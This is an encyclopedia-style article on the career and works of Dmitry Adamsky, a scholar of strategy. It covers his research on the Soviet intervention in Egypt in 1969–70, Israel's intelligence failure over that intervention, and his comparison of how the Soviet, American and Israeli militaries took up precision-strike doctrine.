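# Dmitry (Dima) Adamsky: career and main works of a scholar of Russian and Israeli strategy

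## From Israel's defence establishment to Reichman University

Dmitry (Dima) Adamsky is an Israeli scholar of international security who studies how Russia, Israel and the United States think about war. He is a full professor at Reichman University (formerly the Interdisciplinary Center, or IDC) in Herzliya, Israel, where he heads the undergraduate honours track in strategic studies. Before becoming an academic, he worked for the Israeli Ministry of Defense and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF).

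Adamsky is known mainly for four books. *Operation Kavkaz* (2006), written in Hebrew, covers the Soviet military intervention in Egypt in 1969–70 and the related failure of Israeli intelligence. *The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010) compares how the Soviet, American and Israeli armed forces responded to precision weapons and information technology. *Russian Nuclear Orthodoxy* (2019) traces the spread of the Russian Orthodox Church into the country's nuclear forces, and *The Russian Way of Deterrence* (2023) examines Moscow's use of threats and limited force. A fifth book, *The New Commissars*, concerns political officers and ideology in the Russian military. In *Dmitry Adamsky*, the Estonian think tank ICDS still listed it as forthcoming in May 2026.

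### Strategic culture and coercion

In Adamsky's field, strategic culture means the shared habits of thought through which a country's leaders and officers understand war and the use of force. Coercion means influencing an opponent by threatening force or using limited force. Deterrence is coercion meant to prevent an opponent from doing something, as when a government promises to retaliate if a neighbour's army crosses the border. Compellence is coercion meant to make an opponent do something or stop doing it, as when the same government bombs the neighbour until the army withdraws.

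Everyday English often uses "deterrence" for both deterrence and compellence, and according to Adamsky, Russian practice also combines the two. His phrase "deterrence à la Russe" refers to this Russian approach to coercion, and the title of his 2023 book uses "deterrence" in the same broad sense.

According to the review *How Can “Deterrence à la Russe” Explain Israel’s October 7 Failure?*, published by the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in Tel Aviv, Adamsky also holds that nobody can understand how a state coerces others without considering that state's strategic culture. If that is right, a general theory of deterrence based on what any rational government would do will go wrong in particular countries, and analysts have to know what the officers there read, teach and take for granted.

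A reviewer of Adamsky's work for H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for scholarly reviews, described Israeli strategic culture as anti-intellectual, especially in the military. The reviewer wrote that courses on the theory of war and strategy had become a nearly negligible part of the curriculum at the IDF's National Defense College, and that only 74 of the 3,057 articles published between 1948 and 2000 in the IDF's professional journal, *Ma'arachot*, dealt with theory. The reviewer concluded that the typical Israeli staff officer lacks the theoretical skills that operational planning demands, and credited Adamsky with showing the same gap in how the IDF thinks about deterrence. The article count is a crude measure of how officers think, since editors choose what a journal prints and officers can learn theory elsewhere, but it illustrates the kind of evidence that scholars of strategic culture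 look for.

### Government service and the doctorate

Before his academic career, Adamsky worked in intelligence analysis and strategic policy planning at the Ministry of Defense and in the IDF, according to his Reichman University faculty profile, *פרופ' דמיטרי אדמסקי*. As a planner, he was assistant secretary of a committee tasked with formulating Israel's national security concept, the general principles on which the country plans its defence. *Dima Adamsky*, from the educational organisation Tikvah, identifies it as the Dan Meridor Committee, named after the Israeli politician who chaired it.

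An assistant secretary supports the work of a committee whose members are responsible for its conclusions. None of Adamsky's published biographies credits him with any particular part of the concept, so the post is evidence that he was close to the work, not that he wrote any of it. The biographies also do not date his government years. The university's phrase "more than twenty years" covers his combined time as civil servant, professor and government consultant, so it does not show when he left the ministry.

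Reichman University lists a PhD from the University of Haifa for Adamsky, but gives no year, subject or supervisor, and lists no earlier degrees. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, records in *Dr. Dmitry Adamsky* that he was both a pre-doctoral and a post-doctoral fellow at Harvard before 2010. He must therefore have finished the degree between the two fellowships, before his move to Herzliya.

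### Harvard, Herzliya and the visiting posts

Stanford University Press published *The Culture of Military Innovation* in January 2010 and introduced Adamsky as a fellow of Harvard's National Security Studies Program. The publisher also listed past visiting fellowships at Columbia University's Institute of War and Peace Studies and at the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, so both, or at least the first, date from before 2010. In 2012 he and the Norwegian historian Kjell Inge Bjerga published an edited volume, *Contemporary Military Innovation*.

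Adamsky joined the Lauder School of Government, Diplomacy and Strategy at IDC Herzliya in 2010. He was probably promoted to full professor between 2012 and the middle of 2018. A Wilson Center biography that mentions a prize from 2012 calls him an associate professor, so he held that rank in 2012 or later. Tikvah gives him the same rank while he was "working on a book on Religion and Strategy", presumably his study of church and nuclear forces, published in April 2019. By July 2018 the French institute Ifri, which published his *Moscow’s Syria Campaign* that year, was calling him "Professor". The later limit is not firm, because English-language biographies use that word loosely.

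Adamsky was already running the honours track when he was still an associate professor. Its English name was then Strategy and Decision Making, but the university now calls it Strategic Studies. His second edited book, *How Do Leaders Make Decisions?* (2019), which he prepared with the political scientist Alex Mintz, was also about decision-making.

Two European posts seem to have come later. *Dmitri Adamsky* (2020), published by the Fletcher Initiative on Religion, Law, and Diplomacy at Tufts University for a talk that November, lists only Harvard, Columbia and the Norwegian institute as his earlier affiliations. Stanford's author note for *The Russian Way of Deterrence*, published in October 2023, lists him as a visiting professor at Vytautas Magnus University in Lithuania. *The New Commissars* (2025), a lecture announcement from Columbia's Harriman Institute, adds a visiting professorship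 at the University of Zurich, at its Center for Eastern European Studies. Speakers' biographies are short and leave things out, so a missing post in 2020 is only weak evidence that he had not yet held it.

Adamsky is an associate of the Project on Managing the Atom, a research group on nuclear issues at Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, according to the center's page *Dmitry (Dima) Adamsky*. This position is separate from his early fellowships. The center also mentions an earlier affiliation with Oxford but gives no role or date. In May 2026, ICDS listed both Reichman University and the Belfer Center as his institutions.

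Adamsky has also consulted for governments on both sides of the Atlantic, according to Reichman University, and some of his policy work is public. *Deterrence à la Russe*, an online session held on 1 June 2021 by the Russia Strategic Initiative, a US military programme for research on Russia, covered the strengths, weaknesses and policy implications of the approach that Adamsky had named. He also gave the last of the programme's three workshops on Russia's new Main Military-Political Directorate, which was announced on the US defence information-sharing site APAN. The directorate's political officers are the subject of *The New Commissars*, so officials heard some of this research before it became a book.

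### The route into Russian military thought

Adamsky's official biographies list his research subjects but not his reasons for choosing them. The dates of his publications show the order in which he took up these subjects.

Adamsky first studied a Soviet force that Israel had fought and Israeli intelligence had misjudged, in *Operation Kavkaz*. By June 2007 he had moved to a subject that did not involve Israel, how the Soviet Union perceived the Chinese threat in the 1960s and 1970s. *Multipolar Nuclear Dynamics in the Middle East*, by the Long Term Strategy Group, a research firm that worked for the US Department of Defense, cites this study in a footnote. The firm treated it as a companion to its own inquiry into crises among several nuclear powers, in which a move aimed at one rival can alarm another. Adamsky's comparison of the Soviet, American and Israeli militaries followed in 2010.

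In February 2013 he published "The 1983 Nuclear Crisis" in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*. It covers one of the most dangerous moments of the late Cold War, when NATO's Able Archer exercise simulated a nuclear strike in Europe in November 1983. Adamsky looked at the danger that deterrent threats will be too frightening, whereas the usual worry is that they will be too weak to believe. According to the publisher's abstract, which the Rising Powers Initiative reproduced, he argued that American deterrence strategy nearly provoked a Soviet nuclear overreaction by almost turning the exercise into the prelude to a preventive Soviet attack. A government that already fears a first strike may mistake a rehearsal for a real attack, and frightening threats give it more reason to strike first.

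He presented this as an alternative reading of Soviet and American conduct, based on newly available sources. He used it to propose a new mechanism for judging how well deterrence is working, according to the Wilson Center's *NPIHP Partner Publishes Article on Able Archer Crisis and Deterrence Theory* (2013). But if Soviet leaders were less alarmed in 1983 than Adamsky thought, Able Archer is a poor example of deterrence overshooting, even if overshooting is a real danger in principle.

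Until 2018 his work on Russia was mostly historical and mostly about the Soviet period, but he then turned to contemporary subjects. In *Moscow's Syria Campaign* he examined a war that Russia was still fighting. He asked how Moscow had designed the campaign, how it rated its performance against its own aims, and what its officers had learned, and he argued that the experience might greatly influence Russian strategic thought. This focus on what Russian officers think they achieved, whatever an outsider would say, is typical of a scholar of strategic culture. His book on the church followed in 2019 and his book on deterrence in 2023.

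Adamsky's research moved from Israel's encounter with Soviet forces, through Soviet history, to present-day Russia, and he kept writing about Israel. Several of his early works also deal with misjudgement. Israeli analysts misjudged Soviet intentions in 1970, and on Adamsky's reading Soviet leaders came close to misjudging a NATO exercise in 1983. His background as an intelligence analyst may well have drawn him to such cases, but this cannot be established from his publications.

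Colleagues have noted that Adamsky's work combines several fields. Introducing Kofman, Massicot and colleagues' *Book Review Roundtable*, the analyst Michael Kofman described *The Russian Way of Deterrence* (2023) as spanning theories of strategic culture, theories of deterrence and Russian area studies. Stephen Peter Rosen, a professor of national security at Harvard, endorsed all three of Adamsky's Stanford books and said that only Adamsky could have written this one. Rosen's praise should be discounted somewhat, since publishers print endorsements to sell books. Both descriptions agree, however, that Adamsky's work is unusual because he reads Russian military writing closely and also argues with Western theory.

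### Prizes

The awards fall into three groups: two Israeli prizes, two from international scholarly bodies, and two end-of-year selections by magazines.

| Year | Award | Awarding body | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Annual prize for the best academic work on Israeli security | Unnamed in his biographies | *Operation Kavkaz* |
| 2012 | Annual prize for the best academic work on Israeli security | Unnamed in his biographies | *The Culture of Military Innovation* |
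| 2012 | Amos Perlmutter Prize | *Journal of Strategic Studies* | Almost certainly "The 1983 Nuclear Crisis" |
| 2020 | Religion and International Relations Book Award (shared) | International Studies Association | *Russian Nuclear Orthodoxy* |
| 2024 | Best Book of the Year, military, scientific and technological category | *Foreign Affairs* | *The Russian Way of Deterrence* |
| 2024 | Book of the Year | *Engelsberg Ideas* | *The Russian Way of Deterrence* |

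The Perlmutter entry rests on an inference. The Harriman Institute says only that Adamsky received the prize "for his work on deterrence". The prize goes to the best essay submitted to the journal by a junior faculty member, according to *Erica Lonergan Awarded 2025 Amos Perlmutter Prize* from Columbia's Saltzman Institute, and the journal planned to print the 2025 winner in its first issue of 2026. Similarly, Avi Kober's essay on the IDF in the Second Lebanon War won the 2007 prize and came out in February 2008. Adamsky's article on the 1983 crisis is about deterrence and appeared in the first issue of 2013, where this pattern would place a 2012 winner.

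Several biographies say only that Adamsky won the 2020 award. Stanford University Press lists *Russian Nuclear Orthodoxy* as co-winner, even though the publisher would benefit from claiming the whole prize.

Maarachot, the Israeli military's publishing house, published Adamsky's first book, *Operation Kavkaz*, in Hebrew in 2006. This book has also been recorded imprecisely. The Harriman Institute put its title and *The Culture of Military Innovation* inside a single pair of quotation marks, followed by "Stanford UP", as if Stanford had published both or they were one book. Stanford published only *The Culture of Military Innovation*.

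## The Soviet intervention in Egypt, 1969–70

In the spring of 1970 the Soviet Union stationed an air-defence division of about 10,000 men, including two regiments of jet fighters, in Egypt. It had never before put its own forces at risk for a Middle Eastern country. Adamsky wrote about the episode in his prize-winning Hebrew book *Operation Kavkaz*, named after the Soviet code name for the deployment (Russian for "Caucasus"). He also published two articles in English in February 2006. *‘Zero-Hour for the Bears’* is about the Soviet decision to intervene. *‘The Russians are not coming’*, written with the Israeli intelligence scholar Uri Bar-Joseph, is about Israel's failure to foresee it. He published chapters on the subject in edited books in 2007 and 2008.

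### The war along the Suez Canal

Israel captured the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt in the Six-Day War of June 1967, and the Suez Canal became the front line between the two armies. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, did not believe his army could retake Sinai by force. On 8 March 1969 he declared a War of Attrition, a campaign of shelling and commando raids. He hoped to wear Israel down and to show the superpowers that Egypt could destabilize the whole region if they left the situation unchanged.

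Israel kept its air force almost entirely out of the fighting until 20 July 1969. According to Arney's *Arms Transfers and Escalation in Regional Wars*, the bombing then worked so well because Egypt relied on Soviet SA-2 missiles, which could not hit aircraft flying below 500 metres. By October, Israeli pilots had destroyed nearly all the air defences near the canal. Artillery fire fell from 48.8 per cent of Egyptian attacks between March and July to 19.3 per cent between August and December. In September the United States began delivering F-4 Phantoms, which could fly much further into Egypt, and on 7 January 1970 Israel started bombing targets deep inside the country, some near Cairo.

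Soviet crews then took over part of Egypt's air defence. They brought the SA-3, a newer missile that worked better against the Phantom, and flew MiG-21 fighters with Egyptian markings. Cairo and Moscow denied that the Soviets were there. On 18 March Israel discovered Soviet crews at the missile sites. Defence minister Moshe Dayan restricted the deep raids within days, and the last one took place on 13 April.

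That summer the missile batteries advanced towards the canal and Soviet pilots began to challenge Israeli aircraft over it. According to Ynet's *When Israel fought the Soviets*, on 30 July four Israeli Mirages flew in such tight formation that they looked like a single reconnaissance plane on radar. Soviet controllers sent up 24 fighters. More Israeli aircraft were waiting out of radar range, and in less than three minutes the Israelis destroyed five Soviet MiGs without losing a plane. Soviet missile crews retaliated on 3 August, using decoy launch sites with working batteries hidden nearby to bring down one Phantom and badly damage another. An American-brokered ceasefire took effect on 7 August. Egypt broke it almost at once by moving missiles closer to the canal, but the war did not resume.

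### Two Soviet decisions

Historians long explained the Soviet deployment as a response to Israel's deep raids, including the bombing of Cairo. They relied mainly on Mohamed Heikal, an Egyptian journalist and close friend of Nasser. According to Heikal, Nasser flew to Moscow on 22 January 1970 and told the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, "I am a leader who is bombed every day in his own country". Heikal said Nasser then threatened to resign in favour of a pro-American president unless the Soviets helped.

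Adamsky rejects that order of events in a chapter of *The Cold War in the Middle East* (2007), edited by the historian Nigel Ashton. Citing recently declassified material, he argues that Moscow decided to introduce Soviet units into Egypt months before the fighting of 1969 broke out, and that it was concerned about NATO and the American forces in the Mediterranean far more than about Egypt. In the late summer of 1969, when Egypt was losing badly, Moscow changed the force's mission to rescuing its client and chose an air-defence division for the task.

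Arney has assembled the dates in dispute, with Adamsky as the authority for most of the Soviet preparations.

| Date | Event | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| September 1968 | Soviet forces already use the name Kavkaz for smaller deployments in Egypt | Adamsky |
| September–October 1969 | Volunteers, and then air-defence units, train in the Soviet Union | Adamsky |
| 8 December 1969 | An Egyptian delegation goes to Moscow and secures planes, pilots, SA-3 missiles and crews | Memoir of Mahmoud Riad, Egypt's foreign minister |
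| Late December 1969 | Soviet MiGs begin deploying to Egypt | Adamsky |
| 7 January 1970 | Israel begins the deep raids | Not in dispute |
| 22 January 1970 | Nasser pleads for help in Moscow | Heikal |
| 24–25 March 1970 | The first SA-3 batteries become operational | Adamsky |

The case for the second decision is strong. Soviet units were already training in October, so they cannot have been reacting to the January bombing. Riad, a member of the Egyptian delegation, gives separate testimony in his memoir. Heikal's story has much weaker support. No Soviet or Russian source mentions a visit by Nasser that January, though Nasser referred to one in a speech in July 1970 and his successor, Anwar Sadat, describes it in his autobiography. Sadat recalls Nasser remarking on his return that the Soviets would apparently keep their word "this time", which implies an earlier promise. Nasser may well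 have made the trip, then, but to settle details or hurry the Soviets along.

The political scientist Yaacov Bar-Siman-Tov had defended a milder version of the older view, in which Moscow agreed in principle to intervene before the raids and then moved faster because of them. Arney finds no sign that it did. The SA-3s were ready in late March or early April, as Soviet planners had intended.

Adamsky still gives the Israeli air force a role in the intervention. In his account, the second decision was a response to the bombing along the canal that began in July 1969. He rejects only the claim, made by later writers, that the deep raids caused it.

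His evidence for the first decision is thinner. He starts with the Soviet navy, which had lost its Albanian base in 1961 and wanted ports in Egypt. Soviet ships there could watch the US Sixth Fleet and give early warning of a nuclear strike, and air defences on the Egyptian coast would help shoot down American planes in a war. Moscow had already used its leverage to seek ports, asking for naval facilities at Port Said and Alexandria when it replaced the weapons Egypt had lost in 1967. This makes a deployment plausible, but Adamsky goes further and writes that without the War of Attrition the Soviets "probably would have introduced their air defence military units into Egypt anyway".

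The early appearance of the code name is the most concrete evidence for this, but it is weak evidence. By Adamsky's own account, as Arney reports it, the Soviets were still using the name in October 1973 for the advisers who stayed after Sadat sent the regular units home. Since the name covered a few small deployments in 1968 and a group of advisers in 1973, its early use does not show that anybody in 1968 was planning to send a division. There are also signs that the Soviets were reluctant in those years. When Nasser suggested in June 1967 that the Soviet Union take over Egypt's air defence, the Soviet president, Nikolai Podgorny, dismissed the idea. The general in charge of the Soviet advisers in Egypt worried that aggressive moves would provoke the Americans.

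Adamsky's 2007 chapter describes two Soviet decisions. Before the war, Moscow planned to station units in Egypt as part of its contest with NATO, and in the summer of 1969 it gave the order to fight for Egypt. His publications seem to disagree about when Moscow decided because the chapter uses the earlier date and *‘The Russians are not coming’* uses the later one. The later decision is the relevant one for that article, which is about Israeli intelligence, because Israeli analysts had to predict whether Soviet soldiers would join the war.

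### The defeat of 1967

Adamsky traced the causes of the intervention further back in a chapter of *The Soviet Union and the June 1967 Six Day War* (Ro’i and Morozov, 2008). According to Rey (2008), who reviewed the volume in *Cahiers du monde russe*, he shows that the intervention was largely a result of the fiasco of the Six-Day War. Other contributors to the book describe how Moscow stoked the crisis of May 1967 with a false report that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border, and then failed to restrain its allies. In Adamsky's reading, Soviet leaders concluded that they had to control the military situation themselves to avoid losing control of it again.

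This does not fit well with the 2007 chapter's claim that the first decision "did not derive from regional considerations". A government that wants to prevent a repetition of 1967 is thinking about Egypt and Israel as well as the Sixth Fleet. The two motives can coexist, since Soviet leaders wanted naval bases in Egypt and could lose them if Egypt lost another war. But nobody has shown how much each motive counted, and this is part of what Adamsky and his main rivals disagree about.

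### The dispute with Ginor and Remez

Those rivals are Isabella Ginor, a former specialist on Soviet affairs for the newspaper *Haaretz*, and Gideon Remez, a former head of foreign news at Israeli radio. Ginor introduced the code name Kavkaz to Western scholarship in 2002, four years before Adamsky's book. The pair's fullest account is *The Soviet-Israeli War, 1967-1973* (2017).

They agree with Adamsky on the point that overturned the older history. Like him, they hold that Moscow acted for Cold War reasons, that its preparations came before the deep raids, that Heikal misled a generation of historians, and that the intervention can be traced to the humiliation of 1967.

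Ginor and Remez disagree with Adamsky about what Moscow was trying to do. In an interview with History News Network, they treated the Six-Day War, the War of Attrition and the war of October 1973 as "one continuous conflict". Remez wrote in an article for the same outlet that a joint Soviet-Egyptian drive for revenge began within hours of the loss of Sinai and led to Egypt's offensive across the canal in 1973. On this view, the 1970 intervention was a successful stage in that plan. Adamsky describes a Soviet government that changed its policy when Egypt got into trouble. If he is right, Israel's air offensive of summer 1969 caused that change, whereas on Ginor and Remez's account Moscow was heading for a confrontation anyway.

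The weapons were consistent with either defensive or offensive aims. Missiles that kept Israeli bombers away from Egyptian cities could also protect an army crossing the canal if they were moved forward. Moscow did withhold the long-range bombers Egypt had asked for, at least in useful numbers, which looks more like caution than preparation for an attack, but its reasons for doing so are also unclear.

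The troop numbers also differ, partly because the authors count different things. Adamsky's figure of about 10,000 is the strength of the air-defence division. In Perspectives Daily (2018), Ginor and Remez count 20,000 regular Soviet servicemen in Operation Kavkaz, plus several thousand advisers, and say that some 50,000 Soviet servicemen went to Egypt from 1967 to 1973. Remez's earlier article gave 50,000 for the peak of the intervention in 1969–70 alone. The description of the finished book gives some 20,000 for the clash with Israel, so 20,000 is the fairer number to compare with Adamsky's.

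Ginor and Remez rely heavily on the recollections of Soviet veterans and distrust the politicians and journalists who wrote the first histories. This approach led them to conclude that Sadat's expulsion of Soviet personnel in 1972 was an elaborate deception, a claim that a reviewer for History News Network called controversial. Veterans are good witnesses to when they trained, where they landed and whom they fought, but a missile sergeant has no special knowledge of what the Soviet leadership wanted.

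Ginor and Remez can be careful with this material. Vladimir Kryshtob, a naval officer who served on an Egyptian submarine, wrote in 2004 that he had watched the men of a Soviet armoured division come ashore one night in the winter of 1969–70. If he was right, the operation would look much less defensive. Ginor and Remez found a few passing references that might support him, but no first-hand account from any of the thousands of men who would have served in the division, and they left the question open.

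Historians still do not have the Soviet policy papers that would help most. Reviewing Ro'i and Morozov's volume, Carole Fink wrote that there could be no definitive account of the Soviet role in 1967 without presidential, party and foreign ministry papers (Wilson Center, *New Review of The Soviet Union and the June 1967 Six Day War*). The same is true of 1969. The surviving evidence dates the training and the shipments well enough to refute Heikal, but it cannot show who proposed the deployment, what the leadership expected from it, or whether anyone in Moscow thought of summer 1969 as a change of mission. Adamsky's two-stage account seems to me to fit better with a Soviet government that hesitated in 1967 and acted in 1969, but it is still a reconstruction.

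### Why Israel did not see it coming

Israeli leaders approved the deep raids in January 1970 believing that the Soviets would stay out. Adamsky and Bar-Joseph trace how that belief took hold after 1967 and how it persisted despite the evidence against it. It rested mainly on the argument that Moscow would not send a force to Egypt because the force might end up fighting the Americans, which Moscow wanted above all to avoid. Yigal Allon, the deputy prime minister, added that the Soviets had never sent a large expeditionary force outside Europe.

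Military intelligence, known by its Hebrew acronym AMAN, repeated the conclusion in an estimate of October 1969, when Soviet air-defence units were already training for Egypt. AMAN was the only Israeli body that produced such estimates. According to Arney, who draws on Adamsky and Bar-Joseph here, ministers had nothing else to rely on when they weighed the risk of Soviet intervention that winter.

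Information that contradicted the estimate had been reaching Israel since the summer of 1969. Intercepted signals pointed to closer ties between the Egyptian and Soviet militaries. Israel detected T-shaped dugouts at the Egyptian sites where the SA-3s later stood. At the end of January 1970 the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, warned President Nixon that Moscow would ensure the Arab states had the means to rebuff "the arrogant aggressor", and Israel knew of the message.

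Anyone who already believed that the Soviets would stay away could read each of these signs as harmless. The new missile sites might have been intended for Egyptian crews, and the "means" Kosygin promised could have been another shipment of weapons. His letter came too late to affect the decision to begin the deep raids, though not the decision to continue them. The pattern looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time, but analysts whose estimate rested on a general argument about Soviet caution had little reason to re-examine what the dugouts were for.

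Adamsky's account of Soviet motives makes the Israeli analysts' mistake look worse. They thought the American presence in the Mediterranean would keep Soviet forces out of Egypt, but if Adamsky is right about the first decision, that presence was the reason Moscow wanted forces there.

Not everyone in the Israeli leadership shared the belief. Dayan had warned in 1969 that hurting Egypt too badly could bring the Soviets in. Golda Meir, the prime minister, later said of Soviet intervention that "nobody thought of that then". Arney considers this an exaggeration, since ministers had discussed the possibility before dismissing it.

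In the 2007 chapter, which covers both Israel and the United States, Adamsky argues that American intelligence also failed to anticipate the intervention. Washington did not temper Israeli optimism. Yitzhak Rabin, then ambassador to the United States, reported that he had American approval for raids over Cairo, and many ministers relied on his assurance of tacit American support. By 16 February 1970, however, White House crisis planners had a paper on what to do about greater Soviet involvement in Egypt's military operations. That was a month before Israel identified the missile crews, but several months after the crews had begun to train.

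The error hurt Israel mainly in the air. Israel had to give up the deep raids, and it lost five of its roughly 50 Phantoms in three weeks when the SA-3s moved closer to the canal that summer. The nearest batteries were 23 kilometres from the canal and their missiles had a range of 27, so they already covered a few kilometres of the Israeli side. Egypt extended that reach by moving missiles forward after the ceasefire.

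In *מ"הקיץ האלקטרוני" של 1970 לחורף 1973* ("From the 'Electronic Summer' of 1970 to the Winter of 1973"), Shaul Bronfeld argues that the Israeli air force lost its superiority in the summer of 1970 and did not regain it before the war of October 1973. He opens with a remark from June 1972 by Israel Tal, the deputy chief of staff, who was confident that the standing army could stop a full Egyptian attack if one more brigade was in Sinai and the air force performed as everyone knew it could. On the first day of the 1973 war, missiles in the canal zone shot down more than 30 Israeli planes. The SA-6, a mobile launcher that had reached Egypt after 1970, was responsible for most of them, so the intelligence failure of 1969 does not explain all the losses.

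## Why three armies reached the same idea in different orders

Egypt's missiles worried armies far from Suez in October 1973. Guided weapons had let poorly trained soldiers destroy much better trained ones from a distance, as the political scientist Robert Farley noted in *Sunday Book Review* (2010), and losses at that rate would soon have exhausted both sides in a European war. In *The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010), Adamsky traces how the Soviet, American and Israeli armed forces interpreted such weapons over the next thirty years.

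By the late 1970s engineers were learning to link sensors, computers and guided missiles into one system. For example, a radar aircraft spots a tank column far behind the front, a command post assigns the target, and a missile arrives before the column has moved on. An army can treat this as a way to do its existing job better. The Revolution in Military Affairs (RMA) is the stronger claim that such systems change the nature of war. If an army can destroy whatever its sensors find, massing tanks for a breakthrough becomes ruinous, a defender can hit an attacker before he sets out, and conventional weapons can do tasks that once required nuclear ones. An army that accepts this claim has to reorganise itself entirely as well as buy the missiles.

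One might expect countries with similar technology to draw similar conclusions at about the same time. Adamsky found that they did not.

| Country | Weapons | Use in battle | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Never fielded in large numbers | Small, local attempts in Afghanistan | Mid-1970s to 1984 |
| United States | In development from the late 1970s | Gulf War, 1991 | Late 1980s to 1992 |
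| Israel | In service by 1982 | Lebanon, 1982 | Mid-1990s to 2006 |

### Soviet theory without the weapons

Under Soviet plans for a war in Europe, troops would advance in successive waves, spread out so that a nuclear strike could not destroy them all. They would then come together at the front, too close to NATO's soldiers for NATO to use nuclear weapons. In the mid-1970s Western planners realised that they could not hold off such an attack and looked for ways to hit the second wave before it reached the front. NATO's planners submitted their final proposals in October 1981, and the US Army released its own version, AirLand Battle, a year later.

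Soviet officers studied these plans closely, but Adamsky holds that they had already begun developing their theory. From the mid-1970s they wrote that microelectronics, lasers and precision weapons were bringing a third revolution in twentieth-century warfare, after those brought by mechanisation and nuclear missiles. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff from 1977, argued that adjusting the old methods would no longer be enough.

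The theorists' main invention was the "reconnaissance-strike complex", a single system of sensors, command links and long-range weapons. Tank groups would break into NATO's rear early in a war under cover of its fire, an idea the theorists revived from Soviet writing of the 1930s. General A. D. Danilevich, a close associate of Ogarkov, drafted five classified volumes of guidance, and the General Staff tested the ideas in large exercises between 1980 and 1984.

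"Theory before technology" describes the Soviet Union only in that its officers theorised about weapons they did not own. They had watched American tests in the late 1970s and assumed that the Americans understood what they were building. A Soviet military dictionary called the reconnaissance-strike complex a foreign term, while American specialists described it as a Soviet invention with no Western equivalent.

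Ogarkov never got his new army. He fell out with the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, over Afghanistan and weapons purchases, and lost his post in September 1984. Mikhail Gorbachev's government had other priorities, and the Soviet economy could not have supplied the equipment anyway.

### American weapons without a theory

William Perry, the Pentagon official in charge of the new weapons, said in 1978 that they had "the potential for revolutionizing warfare". His programme had the narrower aim of sparing the United States from matching the Soviet Union tank for tank. That same year, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, combined its work on sensors and guided missiles in a project called Assault Breaker. According to Adamsky's chapter on the United States, most of the defence establishment saw the results as "force multipliers", meaning equipment that made existing units more effective.

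American officials had plenty of access to Soviet thinking. The CIA circulated a translation of a major Soviet work on the subject in 1974, and by the early 1980s its analysts could describe the reconnaissance-strike complex accurately. Yet US intelligence forecast that new technology would bring only "evolutionary improvements in individual systems". Senior defence officials learned that American strike weapons worried Moscow and concluded that the United States should buy more of them.

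The change came from the Office of Net Assessment, a Pentagon unit of about a dozen experts who compared the long-term strengths of the United States and its rivals. Its director, Andrew Marshall, read Soviet military writing himself instead of relying on intelligence summaries. He also hired researchers to interview Soviet émigrés, whom the CIA generally ignored as too biased. In 1982 he wrote that any assessment of the strategic balance should include one done as Soviet officers would do it, using their scenarios and measures of success.

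Marshall's ally, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, co-chaired a government commission on long-term strategy. In 1987 its members stated that the Soviets fully appreciated what the new weapons meant for war and that the Pentagon did not. Marshall's office began studying the Soviet theory in detail in 1989 and completed its assessment in 1992. The staff concluded that the Soviets had been right, and that new methods and organisations would give a longer-lasting advantage than better weapons. They dropped the Soviet term "military-technical revolution" because it overemphasised technology, and adopted "revolution in military affairs", also from Soviet writing.

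By then the Gulf War had shown everyone what the weapons could do. Within a year of Marshall's memorandum, five task forces were studying the revolution in military affairs (RMA), and in 1997 the Pentagon accepted in its main defence review that the revolution was happening. But the armed forces mostly embraced the technology, the part of the idea that Marshall had tried to play down.

### Israeli victory without a theory

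In the summer of 1982 Syria moved anti-aircraft missiles into Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. Israeli drones and radar aircraft tracked the batteries while other units jammed Syrian communications and fired missiles that homed on radar signals. The Israeli air force destroyed 19 batteries in two hours and shot down more than 20 Syrian MiGs in the next few hours, without losing a plane. Adamsky writes that the air force had fought as one enormous reconnaissance-strike complex, using equipment that neither superpower had yet produced.

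Israeli commanders attributed their success to good equipment and clever improvisation, and did not change their doctrine. In 1987 Dan Meridor, whose national security committee Adamsky later served, recommended shifting money from tanks to guided weapons. The defence minister, Yitzhak Rabin, bought the weapons but fitted them into the existing army. Eliot Cohen and Michael Eisenstadt, writing for the Washington Institute, described Israeli reactions to the RMA as "uniformly negative" and found this surprising in such a high-tech society.

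A few retired generals and academics tried to supply the missing theory. The General Staff approved their Operational Theory Research Institute in 1994, and most senior officers took its course. Under Brigadier General Shimon Naveh and others, the institute combined Soviet military theory with systems theory, architecture and postmodern philosophy. Marshall brought an American delegation to Israel in 1997, and the following year the IDF's journal, which had rarely printed theory, devoted a whole volume to the RMA.

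This work led to a new concept of operations, which the chief of staff, Dan Halutz, approved in April 2006. It favoured precision fire, mostly from the air, over advances by heavy armour, and treated captured territory as a burden. A few months later Israel went to war with Hezbollah in Lebanon and fought poorly. Some field commanders could not understand their superiors' orders because the orders were full of the institute's vocabulary.

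Farley found that technology and doctrine developed in much the same order in Israel as in the United States, and the dates support this. Both countries had the weapons first and won a battle with them before the theory was widely accepted. The Israeli case is odd mainly because such a complete victory changed so little for more than a decade.

### The explanation from cultural psychology

Adamsky attributes these differences to how people in each country habitually reason. He begins with the anthropologist Edward Hall's distinction between high-context and low-context societies. People in high-context societies speak indirectly and expect listeners to gather the meaning from the situation, while people in low-context societies say what they mean. High-context societies also tend to be collectivist and hierarchical, and low-context ones individualist and egalitarian.

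Psychologists have linked these kinds of society to two styles of thinking. Holistic thinkers attend to a whole scene and the relationships within it, and are comfortable with contradiction and change. Analytic thinkers isolate an object from its surroundings and apply rules to it. A military revolution is a change in the relationship between weapons, organisations and ways of fighting, so Adamsky expects holistic thinkers to notice it sooner. He describes Russia as high-context and holistic, and the United States as low-context and analytic. He claims only a greater aptitude, and allows that individuals anywhere can reason in either style.

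In the American case, Adamsky argues that analysts were trained to focus on one object at a time, so they asked what a guided missile would do to a column of Soviet tanks. Few asked what war would be like once both sides had such missiles. A working group that Marshall co-chaired in 1988 noticed that American studies dealt with the cost, feasibility and timing of particular weapons, while Soviet authors assumed that whole families of weapons would arrive and considered the consequences.

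Adamsky also describes American thinking as inductive, meaning it builds general ideas from observed cases. Most officers therefore accepted the RMA only after seeing the Gulf War. The American distrust of concentrated power also left the Joint Chiefs of Staff weak and each service in charge of its own doctrine, so no central staff had the job of working out what the new weapons meant for the armed forces as a whole. Together these habits produced a gap of about a decade between the weapons and the theory.

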